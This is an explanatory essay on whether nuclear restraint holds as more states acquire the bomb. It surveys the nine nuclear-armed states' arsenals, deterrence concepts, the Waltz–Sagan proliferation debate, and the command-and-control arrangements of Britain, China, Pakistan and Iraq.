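# Whether nuclear restraint holds as more states get the bomb

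## Which states have nuclear weapons, and how is deterrence supposed to work?

Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei, and the most powerful designs also fuse light nuclei. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima and then one on Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since. Nine states now have them, and scholars have long disagreed about whether this restraint will last as more states get them. Optimists about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, think it makes war rarer because any government will hesitate to attack a country that can destroy its cities. Pessimists think it makes nuclear use more likely, through accident, weak control over the weapons or a reckless decision by a government new to them.

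Both camps rely on deterrence theory that strategists developed mainly in the 1950s and 1960s for two superpowers, the United States and the Soviet Union. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, with arsenals ranging from about 60 warheads to more than 5,000. Does the restraint that held between two rivals, perhaps with some luck, also hold among nine or more?

### From one state to nine

The United States tested its first nuclear device on 16 July 1945, three weeks before it bombed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union, whose arsenal Russia later inherited, followed in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Only these five count as nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The treaty limits the term to countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, as *Ядерні держави світу*, a Ukrainian guide from Типовий Київ, explains. Of the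 states that got the bomb later, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003. Possession matters more than legal status for questions of war and peace, so "nuclear-armed state" here means any state that has built nuclear weapons and kept them. This excludes South Africa, which dismantled its small arsenal, and Ukraine, which handed its inherited Soviet warheads to Russia.

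The dates are harder to fix after 1964. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons and has announced no test. Its reactor near Dimona started up in the early 1960s, and historians generally date its first usable weapons to the second half of that decade. That would make Israel the sixth nuclear-armed state, although it usually appears last in the table. India exploded a device on 18 May 1974, called it peaceful, and did not test again until May 1998. Pakistan responded with its own tests later that month. A study of India's first years with the bomb could therefore start in either 1974 or 1998, and the choice can change the findings. North Korea, which first tested in October 2006, is the most recent state to get the bomb. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) still counted the same nine nuclear-armed states in December 2026, all of them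 absent from a New York conference on a treaty that bans the weapons.

The most widely used public estimates of their arsenals come from the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In its latest edition Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, give these approximate figures for January 2026:

| State | First test | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
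|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | none acknowledged | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| **World** | | **4,012** | **9,745** | **12,187** |
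| of which on high alert | | 2,100–2,200 | | |

Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile also includes stored warheads that a state could bring into service after some preparation, and the total inventory also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The high-alert figure is available only as a world total. Nearly all warheads on high alert are Russian or American. France and Britain have a smaller number, and China and India may occasionally keep a few ready.

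Some of these numbers are much less certain than others. The United States has at times published the size of its stockpile, but Israel publishes nothing. The figure for North Korea is a guess at how many warheads it has assembled, and it has enough material for at least 90. Official data on Russian and American deployments also stopped when New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range forces, expired in February 2026.

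Russia and the United States still own about 83 per cent of the usable warheads, which leaves roughly 1,650 for the other seven states. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the 1986 peak at about 70,300 warheads, and the world total has fallen a long way since. It keeps falling only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling old warheads. Military stockpiles rose by about 130 warheads in 2025. Some 90 of those are Russian, and Kristensen and Korda attribute the Russian increase largely to a revised estimate of the country's shorter-range weapons. China accounts for about 20 of the rest, and India and North Korea for about 10 each.

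### How the threat is meant to work

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable harm in return. It differs from defence, which tries to stop an attack from succeeding. A government that relies on deterrence may be unable to stop an incoming missile, but it can strike back.

In a simple model, deterrence holds as long as p × C is larger than G, where G is what a government hopes to gain by attacking, C is the loss it would suffer from retaliation, and p is its own estimate of the chance of retaliation. Nuclear weapons make C so large that deterrence can hold even when p is small. If losing several cities would be a hundred times as bad as the prize is good, even a 2 per cent chance of losing them should be enough to stop the attack. This is the reasoning behind small arsenals. China's declared aim is to keep its forces at the minimum that national security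 requires, and it has lived for decades with far fewer warheads than the United States.

Deterrence can fail because p is a belief held by particular people, who may have bad information or may not be doing this sort of calculation. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Korda warned that some nuclear-armed states are drifting towards authoritarian rule, and that observers can no longer assume that leaders there will receive accurate data in a crisis or act rationally. The expression also leaves out accidents, which don't result from anyone weighing gains and losses.

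Two rivals are in a state of **mutual vulnerability** when each can devastate the other and neither can prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union reached this state during the Cold War, and many strategists came to see it as a source of stability, since neither side could expect to gain from a nuclear war. On this view, missile defences can undermine stability, because if one side could block most of a retaliatory strike, the other side's threat would lose its force. North Korea therefore tests manoeuvrable missiles that can evade defences, while the Trump administration plans a missile-defence system, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion.

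A rival's vulnerability depends on which forces would survive a first strike. A state has a **second-strike capability** if its forces could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Britain relies on four ballistic missile submarines for this. At least one is always at sea with about 40 warheads, where an enemy would struggle to find it. Kristensen and Korda think the desire for a secure second strike is perhaps the most important reason all nine nuclear-armed states keep modernising their arsenals. Some are much closer to having one than others. India has three missile submarines in service and may have begun sending one on occasional patrols with about a dozen warheads, whereas Pakistan's sea-based missile is still under development and its warheads are stored on land.

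A state can protect its ability to strike back by hiding its weapons or by launching them before the enemy's missiles arrive. Launching in time requires fast, reliable warning, and the US Department of Defense believes China is building a system to provide it. The department says Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes, and that ground radars can then probably confirm it. Russia and the United States likewise require two independent methods of detection before launching on warning. Launching on warning saves missiles from destruction, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

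The pressure to act quickly grows when one missile can carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and one warhead is enough to destroy a silo. Whichever side fires first can in principle destroy the other's entire force with ten missiles and keep 90 in reserve. Real silos are harder to destroy than that, and a country with missile submarines could still retaliate. But the example shows why arms control specialists dislike these missiles. They give each government a reason to fire first in a crisis, before its own missiles are destroyed.

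In a **preemptive** attack, the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike and tries to strike first. The standard example is Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967, although historians still argue over how imminent an Egyptian attack was. In a **preventive** attack, the attacker does not expect an imminent strike but would rather fight now than face a more dangerous enemy later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, years before Iraq could have built a weapon, was preventive. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the remedies differ. Forces that can survive a first strike reduce the temptation to preempt. A state still building its first few warheads has no such forces, and that is when a rival has the strongest reason for a preventive attack.

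**First use** means being the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict, usually in response to a conventional attack that a state fears it cannot otherwise stop. Russia keeps this option open, and its November 2024 nuclear doctrine appeared to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons first. A **no first use** pledge is a promise to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. China has made that promise for decades and repeated it in November 2025. Nobody can verify such a pledge in advance, and some analysts doubt that China's will survive its recent build-up, which includes more than 100 missiles loaded into new silos. Even a government that meant to keep its pledge could use nuclear weapons first if it launched on warning and the warning was false.

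Under **extended deterrence** a nuclear-armed state promises to defend an ally with its own nuclear weapons, as the United States does for the other members of NATO and for Japan, South Korea and Australia. This threat is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on oneself, because the attacker has to think that Washington would risk American cities to defend Warsaw or Seoul. In the terms used above, p is lower. Putting weapons on the ally's territory can raise it, and about 100 to 120 American tactical bombs (weapons of shorter range or lower yield, meant for the battlefield) are thought to be at airbases in five or six European NATO countries, in American custody. France and Britain, partly because they doubted Washington, agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their own nuclear forces against extreme threats to Europe. Sometimes the promise itself is unclear.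 After Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact in September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister suggested that his country's nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis, but according to another report he said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar".

### What "restraint" can mean

People who cite the record since 1945 as proof of restraint may mean that no state has used nuclear weapons in war, that nuclear-armed states have not gone to war with each other, or that nobody has launched a weapon by accident or without authority. One of these claims can be false while another is true. Two nuclear-armed states could fight a war without using nuclear weapons, and an accidental launch could happen when no government wanted war.

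The evidence for non-use is the clearest, since a nuclear attack would be impossible to hide, but 81 years without one do not rule out a substantial risk. If the chance of use were the same every year, and each year independent of the last, that record would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as about 3.6 per cent. At that rate, a nuclear attack within the next 20 years would be slightly more likely than not. The true figure may be far lower, but the record alone cannot establish that, or whether fear, moral revulsion or luck has prevented an attack. Leaders do at least endorse non-use in public. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the three presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They announced no arms-control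 talks, and the other six nuclear-armed states were not party to the declaration.

There is more data on war between nuclear-armed states, because governments threaten and skirmish far more often than they fight wars, and researchers can compare pairs of states that have the bomb with pairs that do not. But the result depends on what qualifies as a war. Many scholars require at least 1,000 battle deaths, so a clash like the one between India and Pakistan in May 2025 may never be counted as a war. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases with conventional weapons, in the two countries' most significant armed conflict in decades. Kristensen and Korda assess that some of those bases have nuclear missions, and SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, said the conflict was among the events "challenging nuclear deterrence logic". An optimist could fairly answer that both governments took deliberate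 steps to keep the fighting conventional, and that it was soon over.

The published evidence is thinnest on accidents. There is no known case of an accidental nuclear explosion or an unauthorised nuclear launch, but that is weak evidence about how close one has come, and the people who know have strong reasons to keep quiet. The information that becomes public can be worrying even in states with long experience of nuclear weapons. British missile submarines spent about 60 to 70 days at sea on each patrol in the 1970s. Recent patrols have reportedly lasted 150 to 200 days because of maintenance delays, and Kristensen and Korda link the longer patrols to possible operating errors, accidents and crew problems.

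As a simpler safeguard, some of the younger nuclear-armed states have stored warheads apart from the missiles that would carry them. Pakistan still does this, and as far as outsiders can tell, Israel does too. Separate storage makes an accidental launch very hard, but it also gives an enemy more time to destroy the weapons before anyone can use them. India seems to be moving away from the practice as it sends submarines on patrol and puts missiles in sealed canisters, ready for launch.

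## Why would more nuclear-armed states mean fewer wars?

Optimists about proliferation accept that nuclear weapons are dangerous to keep, but they expect new owners to fear nuclear war as much as the old ones did. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case for this view. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he found it odd that many people expected future nuclear-armed states to fight nuclear wars with one another when no existing ones had.

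Kenneth Waltz began with the way governments go to war after misjudging how the fighting will go. Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia in the Crimean War of the 1850s. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although they thought their forces were evenly matched. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, its hopes depended on a series of events that was possible but unlikely. These governments could gamble because they expected even a defeat to be slow and limited. Nuclear weapons, he argued, remove that expectation and make the outcome easier to predict. A government only has to estimate how many of its cities the other side could destroy, and an error hardly matters when losing even one or two would be a disaster.

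On this reasoning, a small arsenal can deter as well as a large one, as long as some of it could survive an attack. Waltz thought this easy to arrange, because warheads are small and an attacker would have to find every one. A poor state could deploy ten real warheads and ten dummies and let its rivals suspect it had more. In 1962 American air commanders promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. China in the late 1970s had between 120 and 160 missiles of doubtful accuracy, and one analyst thought the Soviet Union had located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that "virtually all" was not good enough when a mistake might mean losing Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk.

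Waltz also required that a nuclear force be able to wait out a false alarm without firing, and that nobody could fire it by accident or without authority. He expected new nuclear-armed states to meet these requirements because they had every incentive to. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disagrees in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book with the same title that he wrote with Waltz. Sagan thinks these states lack the organisational controls.

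If a small arsenal is enough to deter attack, states have no reason to race for a bigger one, and Waltz predicted that the lesser nuclear-armed states would stop building early. Most of their arsenals are still small, but China, one of his examples, keeps adding warheads.

Waltz argued that deterrence can work even on weak or radical rulers. They do not have to be rational, he said, only unwilling to run catastrophic risks, and even erratic rulers are careful when their own power is at stake. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped provoking Britain once British troops seemed likely to intervene. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya accepted mediation by other Arab leaders after clashes with Egypt in 1977 had grown into air raids. But Amin is an awkward example, because his army invaded Tanzania in 1978 and within six months the war had driven him from power. Waltz could fairly reply that Tanzania had no nuclear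 weapons, so Amin may have thought the risk bearable.

### The condition that the spread be slow

Waltz thought a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would be better than none, and better than a rapid one because states need time to learn to live with the weapons and understand the limits they impose. By his count seven states had them after 35 years, and he imagined a world that would some day have "ten or twelve or eighteen". Forty-five years later there are nine. Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than the pace he would have accepted, so the record is not evidence of what a rapid spread would do.

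He also attributed peace among the great powers only partly to the bomb. The other cause was bipolarity, a world with only two great powers, each of which knows who its opponent is and needs to measure only that opponent's strength. Three of the six reasons in his conclusion concern the United States and the Soviet Union as the two great powers. He did not expect the spread of nuclear weapons to end bipolarity, and it didn't, but the breakup of the Soviet Union did ten years later. Anyone who makes his case today has to base it almost entirely on the weapons.

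Kenneth Waltz accepted that weaker nuclear-armed states might use their weapons. "If such states use nuclear weapons, the world will not end," he wrote, and he thought a few warheads would shock all sides into stopping. A regional nuclear war would break the record of non-use since 1945 but still be compatible with much of his theory.

### How small a chance of retaliation is enough

Waltz's argument implies that an attack is worthwhile only if the gain, G, is larger than p × C, where p is the chance of retaliation and C is the harm it would do. This means p has to be smaller than G divided by C. If defeat in a conventional war would do twice as much harm as victory would do good, attacking is worthwhile as long as the chance of defeat is below one half. If nuclear retaliation would do a thousand times as much harm as the attack would do good, a 0.1 per cent chance of it cancels the gain.

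Suppose an attacker facing a small arsenal estimates a 50 per cent chance that some warheads survive its first strike, a 20 per cent chance that the victim's leaders dare to use them, and a 50 per cent chance that at least one gets through. The chance of a retaliatory hit is then 5 per cent, fifty times the threshold. Even if the attacker had overestimated the danger tenfold, it would still do better to hold back. This is why Waltz cared so little about which side had more warheads. It also explains his answer to people who doubted that a devastated country would retaliate when it had nothing to gain. He replied that the attacker would have to risk its own cities on the victim doing nothing.

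The calculation deters only a ruler who makes it. Nobody can judge a 0.1 per cent chance from experience, and a leader whose generals promise a perfect first strike may treat it as zero. The victim also has to know who attacked in order to retaliate. Waltz thought no government could count on staying anonymous. He even suggested that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to behave well in case another state blamed it for an attack it had not made. That would give Libya a reason to be cautious, but such a mistake could also start a nuclear war.

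Finally, C must be a loss the ruler himself fears. The deaths of millions deter him only as far as he cares about them, or about having a country left to rule. The calculation doesn't cover accidents, so the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito treated accidental war separately in their models of proliferation.

### One-sided and two-sided conflicts

If fear of retaliation holds governments back, the danger of nuclear use should be greatest where only one side can retaliate. The political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) built a model on this idea in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*. They assumed that a conflict may become nuclear if only one side has nuclear weapons, but is unlikely to if both do, because each fears the other's response. They concluded that as more states get the bomb, the chance of a two-state conflict becoming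 nuclear first rises and then falls, reaching zero when every state has it. They accepted that proliferation is dangerous, but thought that leaving some states armed and others not may be more dangerous.

The rise and fall come from the number of mixed pairs, meaning pairs of states in which only one has the bomb. Among ten rival states, there are nine mixed pairs if one state is armed, 25 if five are, and none if all ten are. The number peaks when half the states are armed. Only nine of the world's 190 or so states have the bomb, so that peak is far off, and arming a tenth state chosen at random would make matters worse. This is why the proposal was for *selective* proliferation. Arming the rival of a state that already has the bomb removes the most dangerous mixed pair, although it also creates new ones with the rival's other neighbours.

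The danger falls to zero only if nuclear war between two armed states is impossible, not just unlikely. When all ten states have the bomb, there are 45 armed pairs. If each were even a fifth as likely to end in nuclear war as a mixed pair, the total danger would be the same as when only one state had the bomb. The assumption about mixed pairs is also open to doubt. The only nuclear attacks were on a country that had no nuclear weapons, but nuclear-armed states have since fought non-nuclear opponents in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Ukraine without using nuclear weapons.

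### Ukraine in 1993, Iran in 2012

The most detailed attempt to apply the argument to a single country concerned Ukraine, which had inherited 1,656 Soviet long-range warheads. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, urged the United States to let Ukraine keep them. He expected relations between Russia and Ukraine to worsen, and thought Ukraine could not build an army strong enough to stop Russia, which was about three times as powerful. He also thought no Western country would offer Ukraine a meaningful security guarantee.

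He worked through a surprise Russian attack under the worst assumptions for Ukraine, with Russia destroying every Ukrainian bomber and 90 per cent of Ukraine's 176 long-range missiles. Ukraine would still have 18 missiles carrying 128 warheads. If only a tenth of those warheads got through, 13 would hit Russian cities, which he thought would devastate Russia.

The weak point was that Ukraine, as Mearsheimer acknowledged, apparently could not launch these weapons itself and was still developing a system that would let it. Russia would therefore have had time to attack before the deterrent worked. Mearsheimer thought Russia would hold back even then, because it could never rule out that Ukraine would manage to fire a few warheads.

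He wanted secure arsenals for Europe's great powers, including Germany and Ukraine, and none for the minor powers. Smaller states might lack the money to protect their forces, and vulnerable forces would invite a first strike in a crisis. More owners would also mean more chances of accident, theft or irrational decisions. Even for the great powers, he called nuclear deterrence a "Faustian bargain", acceptable only because a conventional war between them seemed worse.

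Mearsheimer also wrongly predicted that Ukraine would keep the weapons whatever Washington said. In 1994 it agreed to give them up in return for assurances about its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and ThinkScotland's *Is Prof. Mearsheimer being proven right about nuclear deterrence?* (2023) blames the war on that agreement. The invasion bears out his distrust of Western promises and his forecast of conflict, but it cannot show that Ukraine would have been safe during the years it needed to gain control of the weapons.

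Ukraine may not have been seeking a nuclear deterrent. Using Ukrainian and American archives, Sinovets and Budjeryn found that Ukrainian leaders came to claim rightful "ownership" of the arsenal, while American officials, heavily influenced by deterrence theory, assumed the Ukrainians wanted it to deter Russia.

In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, his last application of the theory, Waltz (2012) blamed the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme on Israel's position as the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East. Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and he thought such attacks made its enemies more anxious to get a deterrent. He argued that if Iran tested a weapon, the two states would deter each other and the crisis would fade. He doubted that stopping just short of a bomb would have the same effect, because Israel would fear an unfinished weapon less and would continue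 its sabotage and assassinations.

Kenneth Waltz rejected the view that Iran's rulers were irrational, calling them "perfectly sane ayatollahs who want to survive". He noted that they had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz but had not done so when the European Union announced an oil embargo in January 2012. He also did not expect an Iranian bomb to start a rush by other states to build their own, since Israel's had not done so in the 1960s.

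The essay caused an uproar. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, denounced it at the United Nations (Merry, *A TNI Classic*). Colin Kahl and Waltz debated the matter later that year in *Iran and the Bomb* (2012). Kahl expected a nuclear-armed Iran to support more terrorism and create a risk of nuclear exchange. Waltz answered that more low-level conflict would be acceptable if stability required it. Iran still has no bomb, so Waltz's forecast remains untested.

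### When each side expects the other to give way

Some of Waltz's critics accept his premise that nuclear war terrifies governments but deny that peace follows from it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued this in *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest of a new edition of Waltz's debate with Sagan. In Waltz's account, one side attacks and the other defends, and fear stops the attacker. Trachtenberg replied that many wars have no clear attacker. He argued that neither Britain nor Germany wanted to fight the other in 1939, but each refused to give way over Poland and hoped that the other would. Fear can even make such a standoff worse, because a government that believes its opponent is terrified of nuclear war can exploit that terror by standing firm. If both governments reason this way, neither backs down.

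Suppose again that the loss from nuclear war is a thousand times the prize, so a government accepts a risk below 0.1 per cent. It thinks its opponent is 95 per cent likely to yield, and that if neither yields there is a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war. Standing firm then seems to carry an acceptable risk of 0.05 per cent. The other government makes the same estimate and also stands firm. The real risk is now 1 per cent, ten times the most that either would knowingly have accepted.

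In 1981 Waltz expected the side with more at stake to prevail, and a country defending its own territory usually cares more than one trying to take it. Both superpowers could see this, so the Soviet Union probed cautiously in Berlin and the United States stayed out of Hungary in 1956. Waltz admitted that this reasoning fails where ownership is disputed. His example was Israel, which would not commit suicide for the lands it had occupied, as its neighbours knew. This is a large exception, because many hostile neighbours, including India and Pakistan, fight over disputed territory.

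Trachtenberg also read the Cold War differently from Waltz. Soviet policy hardened soon after the first Soviet test in 1949, when Waltz's theory would have predicted more caution. In the Cuban crisis the Americans accepted a showdown although their secretary of state had warned that it "could well lead to general war". Trachtenberg thinks they would probably have invaded the island if talks had failed, even though they believed some of the missiles there would be ready to fire. He thinks the Soviet Union gave way because it was much weaker, and that political understandings kept the peace after 1963, when the two sides were closer to equal. He has strong evidence of what presidents said in private, but a leader may talk of general war in a meeting and still draw back when the time comes. If he is right, we can learn little from the Cold War about how equally armed rivals behave while their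 main quarrel is unsettled.

### Rulers who expect to fall anyway

Deterrence works by threatening a ruler with the loss of everything. A ruler who expects to lose power and his life whatever he does has much less to fear from retaliation, so C in the arithmetic shrinks towards zero, and even the satisfaction of revenge may outweigh it. Waltz conceded that Hitler, had he possessed nuclear weapons in 1945, would probably have fired them as the Allied armies closed in. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had imagined a related case, in which Soviet leaders facing revolt or defeat strike the United States in a desperate attempt to save their regime.

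Waltz dismissed Wohlstetter's case by asking how a nuclear strike on a country that could retaliate would save anybody's regime. That is a good answer for a ruler who still hopes to survive, but one without that hope might strike for revenge. In Hitler's case, Waltz argued that a doomed ruler loses authority. Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945, and nobody carried out the order. This is thin evidence, because a gas campaign requires far more people to obey than a launch by one trusted missile crew.

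His other answer was that no enemy would push a nuclear-armed state to the point of decisive defeat, so the situation would not arise. This may well be true of foreign armies, but a ruler can also fall to a revolution that no foreign government controls. Such restraint also protects aggressors. Waltz wrote in the debate with Sagan that if Iraq had seemed to have a few bombs when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States would have had to respond differently, perhaps with only an embargo. In that case there would have been no Gulf War in 1991, and Iraq might have kept Kuwait.

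## Why might new nuclear states fail to control their weapons?

Scott Sagan agrees with Waltz that every nuclear-armed state has strong reasons to look after its weapons, but he doubts that these reasons are enough. The soldiers, engineers and storage crews who handle the weapons work inside large organisations that often behave in ways their government never wanted. Sagan set out this theory in a 1994 article, *The Perils of Proliferation*, and revised it as *More Will Be Worse* for his 2003 book with Waltz.

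Sagan's theory assumes that leaders try to act rationally, but that organisations shape what they know, what options they have and how subordinates carry out their orders. Nobody in a large organisation can think through every case, so its members follow standard procedures, take the first option that seems good enough and look for information where they have found it before. They also come to focus on narrow targets and lose sight of what the targets were for. Groups within an organisation compete, too. A missile crew, its commander and the general staff may want different things, and a unit that has made a dangerous mistake has good reason to keep quiet about it.

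Sagan and Waltz agree that stable deterrence has three requirements: a state that already has the bomb must not attack a rival that is still building its arsenal, both sides need forces that can survive an attack, and weapons must be safeguarded against accidental or unauthorised use. For each requirement, Sagan examines the United States before newer nuclear-armed states. He considers it a tough test of his theory because its professional military is under firm civilian control, so any problem there should be worse elsewhere. That is fair for civilian control but less fair for accidents, because the United States also had one of the two largest and most complicated arsenals in the world, and a country with 60 warheads may have fewer things to go wrong.

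### Generals who would rather fight now

Sagan expects officers to favour preventive war more than civilians do. People who think war is inevitable are more likely to choose a military career, and their training strengthens the belief. If war is coming anyway, it seems better to fight before the enemy gets stronger. Officers also learn to value taking the initiative, and they tend to treat the occupation and rebuilding of a defeated country as a problem for politicians.

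There is good American evidence that military leaders may want to attack a rival before its nuclear arsenal grows. In September 1950 President Truman dismissed Major General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week. Senior officers continued to raise the idea in private. Three years later General Nathan Twining, the air force chief of staff, warned his fellow chiefs that if the United States did not act in time it would have "entrusted our survival to the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". In November 1954 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Arthur Radford, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had plenty of weapons.

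President Eisenhower rejected the officers' proposals for preventive war. As far as Sagan can tell, he had no moral objection, but he doubted that war was inevitable and could not see what the United States would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok without a government. Some civilians, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, had also wanted a preventive war, and Sagan does not claim that the United States came close to starting one. But the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons when the officers made their proposals, and on Waltz's theory even a rudimentary arsenal should have stopped them.

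Something similar may have happened in India, where Prime Minister Indira Gandhi rejected a plan by senior officers to attack Pakistan's Kahuta nuclear plant in the early 1980s. In late 1986 the army began a huge exercise near the border, called Brasstacks. The crisis that followed is usually attributed to Pakistan misreading the exercise, but *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (Sagan, 2001) argues that the army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, wanted to provoke Pakistan into a move that would justify an attack on its nuclear programme. Sagan relies on one of Sundarji's associates and on the memoirs of another general, who wrote that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi did not know of the plan. These two recollections are thin evidence for a secret intention, but George Perkovich's history of the Indian bomb describes a meeting in January 1987 at which Rajiv Gandhi considered attacking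 first. Sundarji said that India's cities could be protected from a counterattack but could not say how, and a defence ministry adviser successfully argued against attacking.

In both countries civilians made the final decision. Pakistan's army has governed the country for about half its history, and it controls the nuclear arsenal even when a civilian is prime minister. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister in 1990, said the army did not consult her before ordering the assembly of Pakistan's first nuclear weapon. An argument like Twining's might meet much less resistance there. But India tested a device first and has stronger conventional forces, so Pakistan has had little opportunity for a preventive nuclear attack. We therefore can't learn much from its never having tried one.

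### Weapons an enemy can find

Sagan argues that armed forces do not always try very hard to protect their nuclear weapons, in reply to Waltz, who thought any state could hide a few warheads. A commander with a limited budget may prefer another missile to a concrete shelter for the ones he has. Services are also attached to their traditional work. In the 1950s US Navy leaders resisted ballistic missile submarines, partly because submariners expected to sink ships and partly because the missiles would take money from the rest of the fleet. The programme's supporters needed the backing of a committee of civilian outsiders, and the submarines became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal. The air force planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases that a surprise attack could easily have destroyed. It changed the plan only after civilian analysts from the RAND Corporation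 went over the heads of the officers who opposed them.

Routine can reveal a force that a government has tried to hide. American photo analysts found Soviet missile silos because construction crews built the same triple fences and wide-curved access roads at site after site. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages through an underwater cable in the Sea of Okhotsk and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor near it. In the early 1970s an American submarine found and tapped the cable, learning the patrol plans of the Soviet missile submarines in the Pacific. The Soviets kept using the cable until an American spying for Moscow told them about the operation.

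Newer nuclear-armed states have made similar mistakes. China tested its first weapon in 1964 but had no dependable second-strike capability until the early 1980s. Sagan blames this partly on missile officers who asked for more missiles and did little to protect the ones they had. Pakistani crews built wide-curved roads outside the garages for their M-11 missiles at Sargodha, as Soviet crews had done. Indian intelligence located planned M-11 sites from the communications terminals nearby.

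All this makes it doubtful that armed forces will hide their weapons well, but an attacker would still have to find every one. The United States had months to study Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, yet by the end of the fighting its planners had identified only eight of the 21 nuclear facilities that UN inspectors listed soon afterwards, according to Christopher Clary in *Survivability in the New Era of Counterforce*. Waltz seems to have the stronger argument on this requirement. But a government may not know how safe its weapons are. If it fears losing them in a surprise attack, it may give more people the ability to fire them.

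### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when it orders their use and never to go off otherwise. The American political scientist Peter Feaver made this **always/never problem** central to the study of nuclear command. Many measures that serve one goal make the other harder to achieve. For example, giving the launch code only to the president stops a rogue officer from firing a missile, but it also stops a loyal officer from firing one if the president has been killed.

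*Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Feaver, 1992) distinguishes two ways that new nuclear states can control their weapons. Under **assertive control**, political leaders keep the decision to use the weapons, and often the weapons themselves, in their own hands. They may use electronic locks or store warheads away from the missiles. This makes theft and unauthorised use unlikely, but an enemy might paralyse the whole arsenal by killing a few people or cutting their communications. Under **delegative control**, lower-level commanders hold the weapons and can fire them. They can retaliate even if the capital is destroyed, but the state then depends on the discipline and good judgement of every one of them.

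No government can launch a nuclear strike without handing the weapons to soldiers at some point. Arceneaux and Feaver's *The Fulcrum of Fragility* therefore classifies states by when this happens. A delegative system, as they define it, gives soldiers the ability to fire in peacetime, and an assertive one does so only late in a crisis, after serious fighting. They add **conditional control**, in which leaders keep tight control in peacetime but give it up early in a crisis, when forces begin to mobilise.

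Conditional control has its own dangers. In a crisis, crews assemble and move weapons just when the enemy is watching most closely and may think they are about to attack. Political leaders lose some control over the military when they most need to reduce tensions, and everyone has poor information. Arceneaux (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that such arrangements make nuclear use more likely even if neither side crosses the other's red lines.

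Britain has always had delegative control. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", kept in a safe aboard every missile submarine, that tells the commander what to do if the government can no longer be reached. The crew needs no outside code to launch. China has historically kept tight central control, storing warheads apart from missiles and having a political commissar release them only on orders from the top leadership. The threats each country faced do not explain this difference well, since China kept tight control while it had a hostile Soviet Union on its border, and Britain kept loose control after the Soviet Union collapsed. Arceneaux and Feaver think domestic politics explains more. The British armed forces had a large say in nuclear decisions and resisted electronic locks, whereas China's leaders kept officers out of such decisions. This fits Sagan's view that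 military organisations will shape nuclear policy to suit themselves if politicians let them.

During the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein gave officers in his Special Security Organization control of 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 chemical warheads. Optimists about nuclear proliferation doubted that an insecure ruler would give subordinates such power over nuclear weapons, since they might use it against him. The officers had orders to attack Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad, and they could conclude this merely from losing contact with the capital. On 28 January 1991 American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel both asked Washington about it. The Iraqi officers had much worse information than either government. If the bunker had been in Baghdad, they might have thought it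 was time to attack Israel.

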